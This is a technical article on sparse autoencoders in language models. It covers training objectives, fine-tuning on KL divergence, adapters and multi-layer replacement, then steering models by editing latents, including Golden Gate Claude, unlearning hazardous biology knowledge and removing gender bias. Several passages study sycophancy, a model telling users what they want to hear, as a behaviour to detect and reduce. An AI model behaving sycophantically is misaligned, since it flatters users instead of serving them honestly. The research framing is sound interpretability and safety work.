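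The size of the advantage probably depends on the baseline. All of these autoencoders used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and newer designs reconstruct activations better. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) compared local and end-to-end training using TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. With the local autoencoder inserted, the model's loss fell to 2.60 after 59 hours of training but never reached 2.59. End-to-end training reached 2.60 in 37 hours and 2.57 in 243 hours, an advantage of only a few hundredths of a nat. Karvonen found no advantage for end-to-end training on the same model when the autoencoder could use 160 latents per token, which suggests that the choice of loss matters most when the autoencoder can use few latents per token.

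### Another path to the same output

A model can give the same output for different reasons. In the Dallas sentence, the original model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Suppose an autoencoder at an early layer returned a vector at "Dallas" that some later layer turned directly into "Austin". The prediction would be unchanged, but the Texas step would be gone, and a researcher who studied the latents would misunderstand how the original model works.

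Braun and colleagues worried that training might find a shortcut that relies on a transformation in a later layer that the model normally doesn't use, or uses for something else. Freezing the model's weights doesn't rule this out, because the same weights can act quite differently on an activation they would never normally receive.

Their measurements partly supported this worry. With pure end-to-end training, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with local training, even though the outputs were equally close. Much of the difference was in the vectors' lengths. The end-to-end copies were on average 31% as long as the originals at layer 6 and 15% as long at layer 10. With local training, the layer 6 copies were 92% as long.

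The later layers normalise the stream before using it, so a short vector can have nearly the same effect as a long one. But these layers still add outputs of about the usual size. If the stream has length 10, an added vector of length 1 is a tenth as long. If the autoencoder has shortened the stream to 3.1, the same vector is about a third as long, so later layers have much more influence than in the original model. Correcting for length greatly improved the match, but pure end-to-end training still performed worst.

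Another problem appeared when Braun and colleagues repeated training with a different random seed. Local training found similar decoder directions again, but pure end-to-end training found quite different ones. In the comments on Apollo Research's summary of its paper, a reader tested whether the latents still responded to the same text in both runs despite their different decoder directions. They mostly didn't, and the sets of tokens that activated them overlapped much less between end-to-end runs than between local ones.

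If two runs preserve the model's output equally well with different dictionaries, a low KL divergence is no reason to trust either dictionary in particular as a list of the model's features.

The downstream reconstruction term fixes most of this. Errors at later layers were almost the same as for local training, and different seeds again led to similar features. At layer 6, this took about nine more active latents per token than pure end-to-end training. Some decoder directions closely matched those of the local autoencoder, while another group had no close counterpart there. The reconstructed activations were still too short, at 56% of the original length at layer 6 and 32% at layer 10. The downstream term's weight was 50 times lower at layer 10 than at layer 6, which may explain some of that difference. Braun and colleagues found the weights hard to tune and expect that better settings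 exist.

### The Goodhart objection

Researchers had long judged autoencoders trained on reconstruction by the increase in next-token loss. End-to-end training minimises something very close to that increase, which raises an objection based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. Keeping the loss increase small is therefore part of what researchers want from an autoencoder, so they ought to optimise for it directly.

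This is a fair answer if the goal is a short code that preserves the model's behaviour. It is less convincing if the loss increase is used as evidence that the latents are features the model uses. Local training doesn't use the model's output, so a small loss increase is partly independent evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model needs. After end-to-end training, a small increase mainly shows that the training worked. Goodhart's law would predict the unstable dictionaries from different seeds, since the loss increase stayed small while what it was supposed to indicate got worse.

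The same objection applies to adding the match with later activations to the loss, because that match is then no longer an independent check. Researchers can still use other checks, for example repeating the training run with another seed, or changing a latent to see whether the model responds as the latent's description predicts.

### Only the last 25 million tokens

In the comments on Apollo Research's summary, one of the researchers expected that mixing local and end-to-end training would save a lot of time. Karvonen tried a simple version of this by training an autoencoder on the usual reconstruction loss, then adding KL divergence to the loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run. This cut the loss gap, the difference between the model's next-token loss with and without the autoencoder, by 20 to 50%.

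The mixed loss is

L = ½(‖h − ĥ‖² + α KL), with α = ‖h − ĥ‖² / KL

where both losses are averages over a batch, and α is recalculated for each one. The two losses have very different scales, and Karvonen saw ratios from 50 to 1,000. If the reconstruction loss is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, then α is 500, each term in the brackets is 200, and L is 200 as well. Because the total stays the same size as the old reconstruction loss, a sparsity penalty tuned for the earlier phase keeps roughly its old strength. If α counts as a constant within each step, lowering the KL divergence by 1% is worth as much as lowering the reconstruction loss by 1%.

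The reconstruction term applies at the autoencoder's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues compared activations only at later layers. Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The model's predictions were practically as good as with both terms, but the reconstructions were much worse, so the reconstruction term seems to keep them close to the original activations with almost no harm to the predictions.

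On Gemma 2 2B, the short fine-tune matched or beat training on the mixed loss from the start when the autoencoder used 40, 80 or 160 latents per token, and it took about half the time. With 20 latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. These comparisons used unshuffled activations throughout so every method saw the same data in the same order. In practice, the first phase could use stored, shuffled activations, which could increase the time saved to more than 90%.

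Later work has adapted the idea. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that it can also improve transcoders, as measured by the model's performance when transcoders replace its feed-forward networks. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a fine-tune that changes only the decoder and gives the KL divergence a fixed weight of 0.1. Because the encoder stays the same, each latent is active on the same text as before, and only its effect on the copy changes. A description of a latent based on the passages that activate it would therefore still apply.

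### What the quick fix says about the errors

Such a large improvement from so little training is surprising. If local training had missed thousands of important features, an autoencoder would presumably need a long time to learn them. Karvonen found that rank-2 adapters on the autoencoder's weights gave more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A rank-2 adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, one with two columns and the other with two rows. For an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the adapter has about 136,000 trainable numbers, while the matrix it modifies has 151 million.

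A rank-2 change to the decoder can adjust each latent's direction by a different amount, but only along the same two directions in activation space. A rank-2 change to the encoder likewise changes only how the latents respond to two input directions. So a good part of the avoidable damage comes from errors that many latents share, and can't come from many separate missing features.

Karvonen also tried adding either a low-rank matrix or a tiny neural network after the autoencoder, and each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. But they added almost nothing to an autoencoder he had already fine-tuned. The methods therefore seem to correct the same error, though he didn't identify it.

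Fine-tuning left at least half of the loss gap, and often as much as 80%. The remaining gap may come from describing an activation with so few latents, or from features missing from the dictionary. Neither a short fine-tune nor a small adapter seems able to remove it.

### Better predictions, mixed results for the latents

Karvonen also tested the fine-tuned autoencoders on SAEBench, a collection of tests for how useful latents are. Three of its tests involve interventions. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that relies partly on an irrelevant property and tests whether removing a few latents ends that reliance. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one concept harms detection of that concept but not of others. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as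 the language spoken there.

| Test | ReLU autoencoder after fine-tuning | TopK autoencoder after fine-tuning | Mixed loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | Better | Worse |
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |

The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders. Fine-tuning also made individual latents of the ReLU autoencoders better at detecting labelled concepts. Results for the two designs changed in opposite directions on all three tests, so there is no general answer to whether fine-tuning on the output makes latents more useful.

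The clearest result came from autoencoders trained on the mixed loss from the start. They preserved the model's predictions about as well as the fine-tuned ones, but did notably worse on all three tests and had more trouble with absorption. Karvonen suspected that similar tokens in the unshuffled batches caused the lower scores. But the scores hardly changed when he fine-tuned with batches 16 times as large, which is some evidence against this explanation. He also suggests that the model's real features may be more tangled than these tests reward, so an autoencoder could be more faithful and still score lower. This is possible, but it would need separate evidence, since one could defend any unhelpful dictionary this way.

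### Other ways to use the output

The output can also influence which latents are active. Olmo and colleagues, who measured how unevenly GPT-2 responds to random perturbations, built a dictionary of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe the method as using the model's gradients in the TopK step. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the logit is 0.4b, suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the autoencoder can keep one coordinate. Plain TopK would keep a, because 3 is larger than 1. Multiplying each coordinate by its effect on the logit first would give 0 and 0.4, so TopK would keep b. However, stored activations normally come without gradients, so this approach loses much of the convenience of local training.

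*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses next-token loss in place of KL divergence. It trains an autoencoder to compress a whole step of a model's written reasoning into one sparse code and reproduce the words of that step. Because the target is the text, the latents have to capture whatever helps predict it, whether or not the original model relied on that information.

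### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues adapted the model to a trained autoencoder. They inserted the autoencoder, froze it along with the model's original weights, and added low-rank adapters to the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers. They then trained the adapters to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's output. With Gemma Scope autoencoders and 15 million training tokens, this closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap.

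With the JumpReLU autoencoders, adapters could be trained only in the layers above the autoencoder. Adapters in earlier layers would change the activations that the autoencoder receives, so they could lower the loss by making more latents active. A TopK autoencoder always uses the same number of latents, so adapters could be trained in every layer.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reached a loss of 2.57 in about 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues say their end-to-end runs may not have converged, even after more than a week.

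Adapting only the layer directly after the autoencoder gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. This fits Karvonen's evidence for a simple error that many methods can correct. The later activations also moved slightly closer to the original ones, so there was no sign of the detour that Braun and colleagues had seen. Predictions improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

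Gemma 2 2B scored 49.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Inserting an autoencoder reduced the score to 44.2%, and the adapters raised it to 45.8%, recovering about a third of the drop. The adapters recovered similar shares for the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models.

The adapters change the model that the researcher set out to study. Chen and colleagues argue that inserting an autoencoder already changes it, and that their adapters bring its output closer to the original. The closer match helps if the researcher was going to use the model with the autoencoder in place anyway. But part of the computation now happens in weights that the original model doesn't have, and Chen and colleagues haven't shown that their method leads to more accurate accounts of how the original works. Karvonen's fine-tune avoids this problem, and in his comparison it did slightly better than adapting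 all layers of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the autoencoder.

### Replacing several layers at once

Tracing a computation from latent to latent requires autoencoders at several layers. Their errors compound quickly because each autoencoder receives activations that the earlier ones have already distorted. Researchers usually address this by adding each autoencoder's reconstruction error back at its layer. Karvonen points out that this error term is then often among the largest contributors to the result, and that nobody knows what information it contains.

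Chen and colleagues inserted seven autoencoders into Llama 3.1 8B and got a next-token loss of 7.83. Training adapters with all seven in place reduced the loss to 2.78. With three autoencoders, adapters reduced it from 3.55 to 2.45. These improvements are much larger than with a single autoencoder, but the adapters also account for much more of the model's performance, which makes it more important to ask whether the computation being traced belongs to the original model or comes from the adapters.

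*ReSAE* improves multi-layer replacement without training on the output at all. Much of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there several layers later, so separate autoencoders learn the same information again and again. The method first fits a matrix A and a vector c that predict the activation at a later layer from the activation at an earlier one. The later autoencoder then learns to reconstruct only the remainder,

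r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

To rebuild the full activation, one applies A and c to the earlier layer's copy and adds the reconstructed remainder.

In tests on Pythia 1.4B, with four layers replaced, these autoencoders explained less of the variance in the activations than ordinary ones (78–86%, compared with 82–90%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when each received activations from an undisturbed run. When errors could build up from layer to layer, ordinary autoencoders did better with few active latents, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320 per layer. On Gemma 2 9B, with 160 latents per layer, the new ones roughly halved the increase in loss, from 1.6–2.4 nats to 0.7–1.1 nats, depending on how far apart the layers were.

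*ReSAE* attributes the improvement to latents that no longer use capacity on information carried forward from earlier layers. Some of the improvement may simply come from having more active latents, because each later copy also includes what the earlier autoencoders reconstructed. The fourth copy therefore draws on the active latents of four layers, while an ordinary autoencoder has only its own. Either way, the result shows that a reconstruction loss can better preserve the model's output when given a better target.

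Another option is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several layers together. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists crosscoders for four layers of every base model in that release. The best choice may depend on the use. The new autoencoders in *ReSAE* preserved predictions better than ordinary ones, but ordinary ones were usually better on Pythia at removing a spurious property from a classifier. Removing latents in the new dictionaries sometimes removed useful information too.

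## Changing behaviour by editing sparse autoencoder features

Editing a latent can change a model's behaviour without further training. The experimenter finds latents that seem related to the behaviour, checks whether changing them affects the output, chooses an edit and its strength, and measures the intended effect and any side effects. The edit may have no effect, make the text incoherent or reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks. A behaviour that seems to be gone may also persist through unedited latents.

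### Finding candidate latents

The quickest way to find candidate latents is to search their names on a site such as Neuronpedia. More careful methods compare how active each latent is on two kinds of text. To find latents for hazardous biology, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, counted how often each latent was active on text about bioweapons and on ordinary Wikipedia text. They discarded latents active on more than about 1% of the ordinary tokens and, from the rest, kept those most often active on the biology text.

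In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for latents specific to one language without using text in any other. They took 100 sentences in the language and 100 sequences of random tokens, and kept the latents active in every sentence but not in every random sequence. The random sequences filtered out latents for things like punctuation and whitespace. In Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five latents per language remained at the layer they studied.

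Broader properties can involve many more latents. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* found 1,211 latents, across all layers of the same model, whose activity rises with how much a text reads like a story. Switching them off made the model's writing less story-like and made it worse at picking the right ending for a story, without comparable harm on a test of elementary science.

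### Three edits and the error term

Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i, scaled to length 1, and fᵢ the latent's activation on the current token. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses this edit to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The edit doesn't need the encoder, because the change it makes is the same whatever the latent's current value.

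Clamping instead fixes the latent at a chosen value c. If the decoder runs on the changed activations, the copy changes from ĥ to ĥ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. Ablating the latent means clamping it at c = 0.

Passing this copy to the next layer would also remove the error term, so experimenters usually add it back:

h′ = ĥ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

The two copies cancel, so the only change is along dᵢ. If c equals fᵢ, nothing changes. Without the error term, even this empty edit would alter the model, often by a lot. At a normalised error of 0.2, the typical length of the error term is 45% of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. The drop on MMLU that Chen and colleagues reported, for example, occurred without any edit to a latent. Keeping the error term is a drawback when the aim is to remove a concept, because the term may contain part of that concept.

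The edits also differ in what they do on tokens where the latent is inactive:

| Edit | New activation | Change along dᵢ if fᵢ = 2 | Change along dᵢ if fᵢ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | h + 5dᵢ | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | h + (5 − fᵢ)dᵢ | +3 | +5 |
| Set to zero | h − fᵢdᵢ | −2 | 0 |
| Clamp to −5, only where active | h − (5 + fᵢ)dᵢ | −7 | 0 |

Clamping a latent to 5 weakens it if it is already at 8, so the same clamp can strengthen a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another. The edit in the last row applies only where the encoder activates the latent, so it leaves unrelated text alone. It also gives the latent a negative value, which never occurs during the autoencoder's training.

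Wong and colleagues used a stronger form of removal, which takes out everything that lies along the decoder direction:

h′ = h − (dᵢ·h)dᵢ

Removing a latent's direction from the model's activations has an effect even where the latent is inactive, and it also removes whatever other latents contribute along that direction. When Wong and colleagues removed the top two latents for a language this way, next-token loss increased on that language but hardly changed on others. Removing the English latents, however, had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that information specific to English may be mixed with general concepts and spread over many latents.

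Researchers have also used latents to choose the language of a model's output. They multiplied each selected decoder direction by its latent's average activation, summed the results, and scaled the sum before adding it to the residual stream. The prompts asked for a translation without naming the target language. Across three models and twelve languages, these vectors scored better on average than the other steering methods tested, including some that needed matching sentences in several languages. Language is a favourable case, though, because few latents track it and nearly every word of the output shows whether the edit worked.

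### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers made the best-known edit of this kind by clamping the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value. They applied the clamp at every token and kept the error term. When they asked the edited model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude for about a day. It brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated requests. For example, it suggested that a user with ten dollars to spend drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

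The latent would normally have been inactive on almost all of these tokens. Instead, the later layers received a signal for the bridge at every position, stronger than any that real text had produced. The result was good evidence that the latent affects what the model writes, and that its effect matches the text that activates it.

The bridge demonstration was much weaker evidence that latents give useful control over a model. The researchers had millions of latents to choose from, and the one they used represents a famous object that is easy to spot in the output. A useful edit would have made the model mention the bridge when it was relevant and left other answers unchanged. The demonstration also didn't measure how much accuracy the model lost, or whether simply instructing it to talk about the bridge would have worked as well. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* later offered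 a similar chat interface for Llama 3 8B Instruct and described its control over the model as precise and quantitative. Testing that description requires more ordinary latents and harder aims.

### Detecting a concept without producing it

Strengthening a latent that activates on a concept may do little to make the model write about that concept. The latent's encoder row determines what activates it, while its effect depends on how later layers respond to its decoder direction. In an early layer, a latent may simply indicate to later layers that a certain word has just appeared. Strengthening it then makes the model continue as if that word had just appeared.

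Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on the word "primary". Moderate edits to this latent didn't bring the word into the text, and a very strong edit made the model repeat "school", which often follows "primary". By contrast, editing a latent for "hair" at layer 22 with a suitable strength led the model to continue "She saw a" as a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Too strong an edit made it repeat "hair".

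Arad and colleagues calculate two scores to tell such latents apart. Both start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for a latent's decoder direction. For the input score, they take the tokens that activate the latent most strongly and calculate the share that are also on this list. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82, and the "hair" latent has a score of 0.

The output score requires an edit. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while greatly strengthening the latent, then find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

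P = (1 − r/V) p

and subtract the value of P without the edit. With a vocabulary of 256,000, even a token at rank 100 has a factor of 0.9996, so the score is in practice close to the token's probability after the edit. The "hair" latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. One run of the model per latent is enough, with no examples of the concept. The score probably undervalues latents that change tone or style, since they may raise the probability of many words slightly without making any of the 20 likely.

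They scored 100 random latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round, and latents in between mostly scored low on both. A few scored high on both, but these often produced associated words instead of the concept. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write repeatedly about lenses.

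Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Without selection, the edited models produced about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the latent's list per short text. Keeping only latents that scored at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of the improvement comes from choosing later layers, but selection also helped among latents in later layers, which averaged about 0.8 without it. The selection rule and the outcome measure use the same 20 tokens, so they are closely related.

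AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, and a harmonic mean combines the three scores. The headline result of Arad and colleagues is a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that AxBench's creators had reported for sparse autoencoders. But their own rerun without selection also scored higher than those reported figures, so the fairer comparison is with the rerun:

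| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | AxBench's reported score | Rerun without selection | Output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Measured this way, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. These gains may still overstate the benefit to a user with a particular concept in mind. AxBench pairs each concept with a latent, so removing low-scoring latents drops their concepts from the average instead of finding better latents for them. The selection score is still useful because users can identify latents that are unlikely to work with little effort. Someone whose only candidate scores near zero needs to look for another latent or use another method.

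### Choosing a strength

The same steering strength can be a large change in one model and a small one in another, because activation lengths differ. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they edited. Adding a vector of length 10 would be a substantial change in the Llama model but a tiny one in the Qwen model. It therefore makes sense to choose strengths in proportion to the activation's length and to try a range of them.

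Arad and colleagues chose the strength with the best ratio of concept words to perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to another language model. They discarded strengths that produced more than three concept words per text on average, because such strengths tended to make the text incoherent.

Trying several strengths can also show that a latent's name is misleading, because a test at a single strength may confirm the name and miss other behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a latent in the Qwen model that was most active when the model said that, as an AI, it lacked human qualities. The unedited model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of 500, the model replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, there were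 no disclaimers. Pushing a similar latent in the Gemma model in the negative direction replaced disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

Damage to the text can be hard to detect. Researchers often check for loops and answers of unusual length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks flagged nothing, even though the text's vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual. Low perplexity doesn't prove that the text is good either, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. They therefore recommend measuring the variety of words directly and comparing it with the variety in the unedited model's answers to the same prompts.

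### Removing knowledge of biology

Removing knowledge is a harder test than adding a topic, because the edited model has to fail on one subject while performing normally on everything else. Farrell and colleagues tried this on two small Gemma chat models with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The older model, gemma-2b-it, answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers used only the 172 questions, out of 1,273, that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

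The first edit was to a single latent that was active on text about evolution, adaptation and selective pressure. The test question was what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model gave the correct option, A, a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero, or clamping it to −5 wherever it was active, made no noticeable difference. With clamp values between about −10 and −15, the probability moved from A to C, and by −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The model did as well as before on unrelated questions, even with the latent clamped as low as −30.

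One likely reason zeroing did nothing is that other latents, or the error term, still carried enough of the information. The negative clamp does much more than remove the latent's contribution. On a token where the latent is at its maximum of 10.88, zeroing lowers its activation by 10.88, while clamping it to −20 lowers it by 30.88. The model's confidence in C also suggests that the edit replaced one answer with another rather than just removing the model's knowledge. With the options in other orders, the edit worked in 19 of 24 cases.

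Unlearning many questions required editing several latents at once. Farrell and colleagues tested this on the newer gemma-2-2b-it and compared their edits with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that changes the model's weights. RMU disrupts activations on hazardous text and is meant to preserve them on ordinary text. At similar levels of unlearning, editing latents did more damage than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing, but seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions on web text. Neither result alone fully describes the side effects, because an edit that acts only on certain tokens can have a small average effect on web text and still ruin particular answers.

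They also checked whether the decoder directions mattered by clamping a randomly chosen latent wherever a biology latent was active. On the newer model, this made unlearning much less effective and increased the damage, but on the older one, random directions worked about as well as the biology latents' own. In the older model, the biology latents may have served only to detect the subject, while any sufficiently large change to the activations made the model answer wrongly.

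In either case, the knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone who can run the model without the edit can recover it. Farrell and colleagues say the approach may still be useful when users can reach the model only through a company's servers. They conclude that either the autoencoders or the interventions would have to improve greatly for the approach to match fine-tuning.

### Behaviour that persists through other latents

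Suppressing one latent may have little effect because others can do the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three such latents in the Qwen model, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. With all three suppressed at the same strength, it wrote text structured like a recipe but with placeholders for the ingredients and actions.

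The combined edit was also larger, so they compared it with random changes of about the same size. Their detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts after the combined edit and in 6 of 2,400 after the random changes. Nothing in the latents' names suggested that the model needed them for recipes. Someone who tests latents one at a time can therefore miss both a behaviour's backup mechanisms and the damage from disabling them together.

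Absorption causes a related problem. In the earlier example, the Texas latent is inactive on "Dallas", so setting it to zero does nothing there. If the latent's encoder row is (1, 0), the same as its decoder direction, removing the activation's component along that row would change the activation for "Dallas" from (1.2, 1.6) to (0, 1.6). This removes the Texas part even though the latent was off.

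Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use encoder rows in this way. They select the latents that best separate examples with and without an attribute, then train a small classifier that gives each latent a weight wᵢ. If eᵢ is a latent's encoder row, the edit is

v = Σ wᵢeᵢ

h′ = h − v(v·h)/(v·v)

Gender is an example of why the latents are weighted. One latent may stand for "human and male" and another for "human and female". Removing both latents' directions would also remove general information about people. Combining the directions with opposite weights cancels the shared part and leaves mainly the difference between male and female.

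They compared the encoder-based edit with setting the selected latents to zero, which they call masked reconstruction. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, masked reconstruction failed to remove sycophancy, whereas the encoder-based edit reduced it. Their largest reported gain over masked reconstruction for language models is a factor of 3.6, so typical gains were presumably smaller.

Their experiments on images of faces show the trade-off in more detail. They tried to remove gender from the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without harming its ability to recognise hair colour. The gender skew in the table is the KL divergence between the gender mix of the search results and that of the whole dataset. The last column gives hair-colour performance for the worst-performing group, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

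| Edit | Gender skew | Hair-colour performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Selected latents set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All selected encoder rows removed | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Weighted combination of encoder rows removed | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the latents to zero reduced the skew but made hair-colour recognition almost useless. The test kept the error term, so poor reconstruction can't explain the poor recognition. The weighted edit preserved performance but removed less of the skew than the other two, so it is the better choice only if hair-colour recognition matters.

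The weighted edit is close to an ordinary linear probe, except that its direction must be a combination of the selected encoder rows. Removing the direction of an unrestricted probe increased the skew to 0.146. Bărbălau and colleagues think the restriction helps by preventing the classifier from using accidental patterns in the examples.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses latents to find feed-forward neurons connected with sycophancy, then fine-tunes those neurons instead of editing the latents. A probe that used latents to recognise sycophantic answers was less accurate than one that used activations directly, but the study used latents because a researcher can inspect them and trace them to particular neurons.

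### Removing gender from a classifier

Editing features can also change what a classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for doing this, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell nurses' biographies from professors'. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 63%, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

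SHIFT ranks latents by their estimated effect on the classifier's output. A person then reads examples for the top latents and picks out those that seem irrelevant to the task, which SHIFT sets to zero. Further training on the same biased data is optional. With it, SHIFT also reached 93% without any balanced examples.

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too easy to show the value of latents. In a replication on the small model Pythia-70M, setting 55 gender-related latents to zero gave 88.5% accuracy without extra training. Ten of these latents came from an autoencoder applied to the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and setting only those ten to zero gave 85.6%.

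The post also reports the result of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased data before training an ordinary classifier. With activations from layer 1, this classifier scored 93.7% on the balanced test, about as good as SHIFT with its extra training. With activations from layer 4, which the original experiment used, it scored only 86.5%. So deleting the words works about as well as SHIFT if the experimenter can choose the layer, which a practitioner normally can.

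A reply to the post accepts the criticism but argues that whether a method works is a separate question from whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT did work, in that it removed the classifier's dependence on gender. The reply also points out that deleting words requires someone to know about the unwanted pattern in advance, while inspecting latents might reveal it. This is an advantage in principle, but showing it would require a task where the pattern is not already known and no short list of words expresses it.

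### Predicting side effects before an edit

A model can lose unrelated abilities even when an edit achieves its aim. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites a 2024 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which editing latents strengthened a model's refusal of harmful requests but worsened its performance on unrelated tasks. Researchers usually discover such side effects by making the edit and testing the model. Duan asks whether easily calculated properties of a latent could predict which edits will have fewer side effects.

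The study tested 300 latents in each of four models by adding one unit of each latent's decoder direction at the last token of many texts. It measured stability by comparing the change in the logits for each text with the average change over all texts. A stability of 1 means the edit always moves the logits along the same line. It measured collateral effects by counting how many latents at a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the logits.

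The predictions used information such as how close a latent's decoder direction lies to others in the dictionary, which other latents tend to be active with it, and how strongly it affects the logits directly. Duan then compared latents that the method predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy, on new texts:

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral effects, clean / messy |
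|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening helped in every model, but in different ways, and the improvement in Gemma was very small. The best single predictor of side effects also varied by model. In GPT-2 small, it was how crowded the dictionary is around the latent's direction, while in the Llama model it was the latent's direct effect on the logits. Anyone using the method on a new model therefore has to measure side effects for a sample of its latents first.

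Stability is also low in the two larger models, at about 0.2, which means that the same edit changes the logits in quite different directions depending on the text, even for the latents that looked cleanest. These figures may not hold for stronger edits, since a one-unit edit is tiny compared with the activations that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Gemma 2 2B. Duan also counts changes in later latents, which may not correspond to wrong answers. The screen can reduce the number of latents to test, but choosing among them still requires running the edited model on the tasks that matter.

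## Training a filter on next-token loss

Training a filter starts with examples of the wanted behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to search a dictionary of features. Suppose she wants a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. She collects ambiguous requests with replies that ask a suitable question, and clear requests on which the model should behave as before. She chooses the filter's form, its layer and the tokens it acts on, then trains it with the model frozen. Finally, she tests it on new requests of both kinds and on unrelated tasks.

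### Forms and sizes

The sizes below assume a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The simplest filter, m(h) = h + s, adds the same vector s to every activation and has 4,096 trainable numbers.

Representation fine-tuning lets the change depend on the activation. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) computes

m(h) = h + R'(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Rh is the activation's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is its new position. R' (R with its rows and columns swapped) turns the difference, Wh + b − Rh, back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The part of the activation at right angles to the r directions stays the same. R and W have 4,096r numbers each and b has r, so an edit of rank 4 has 32,772 numbers.

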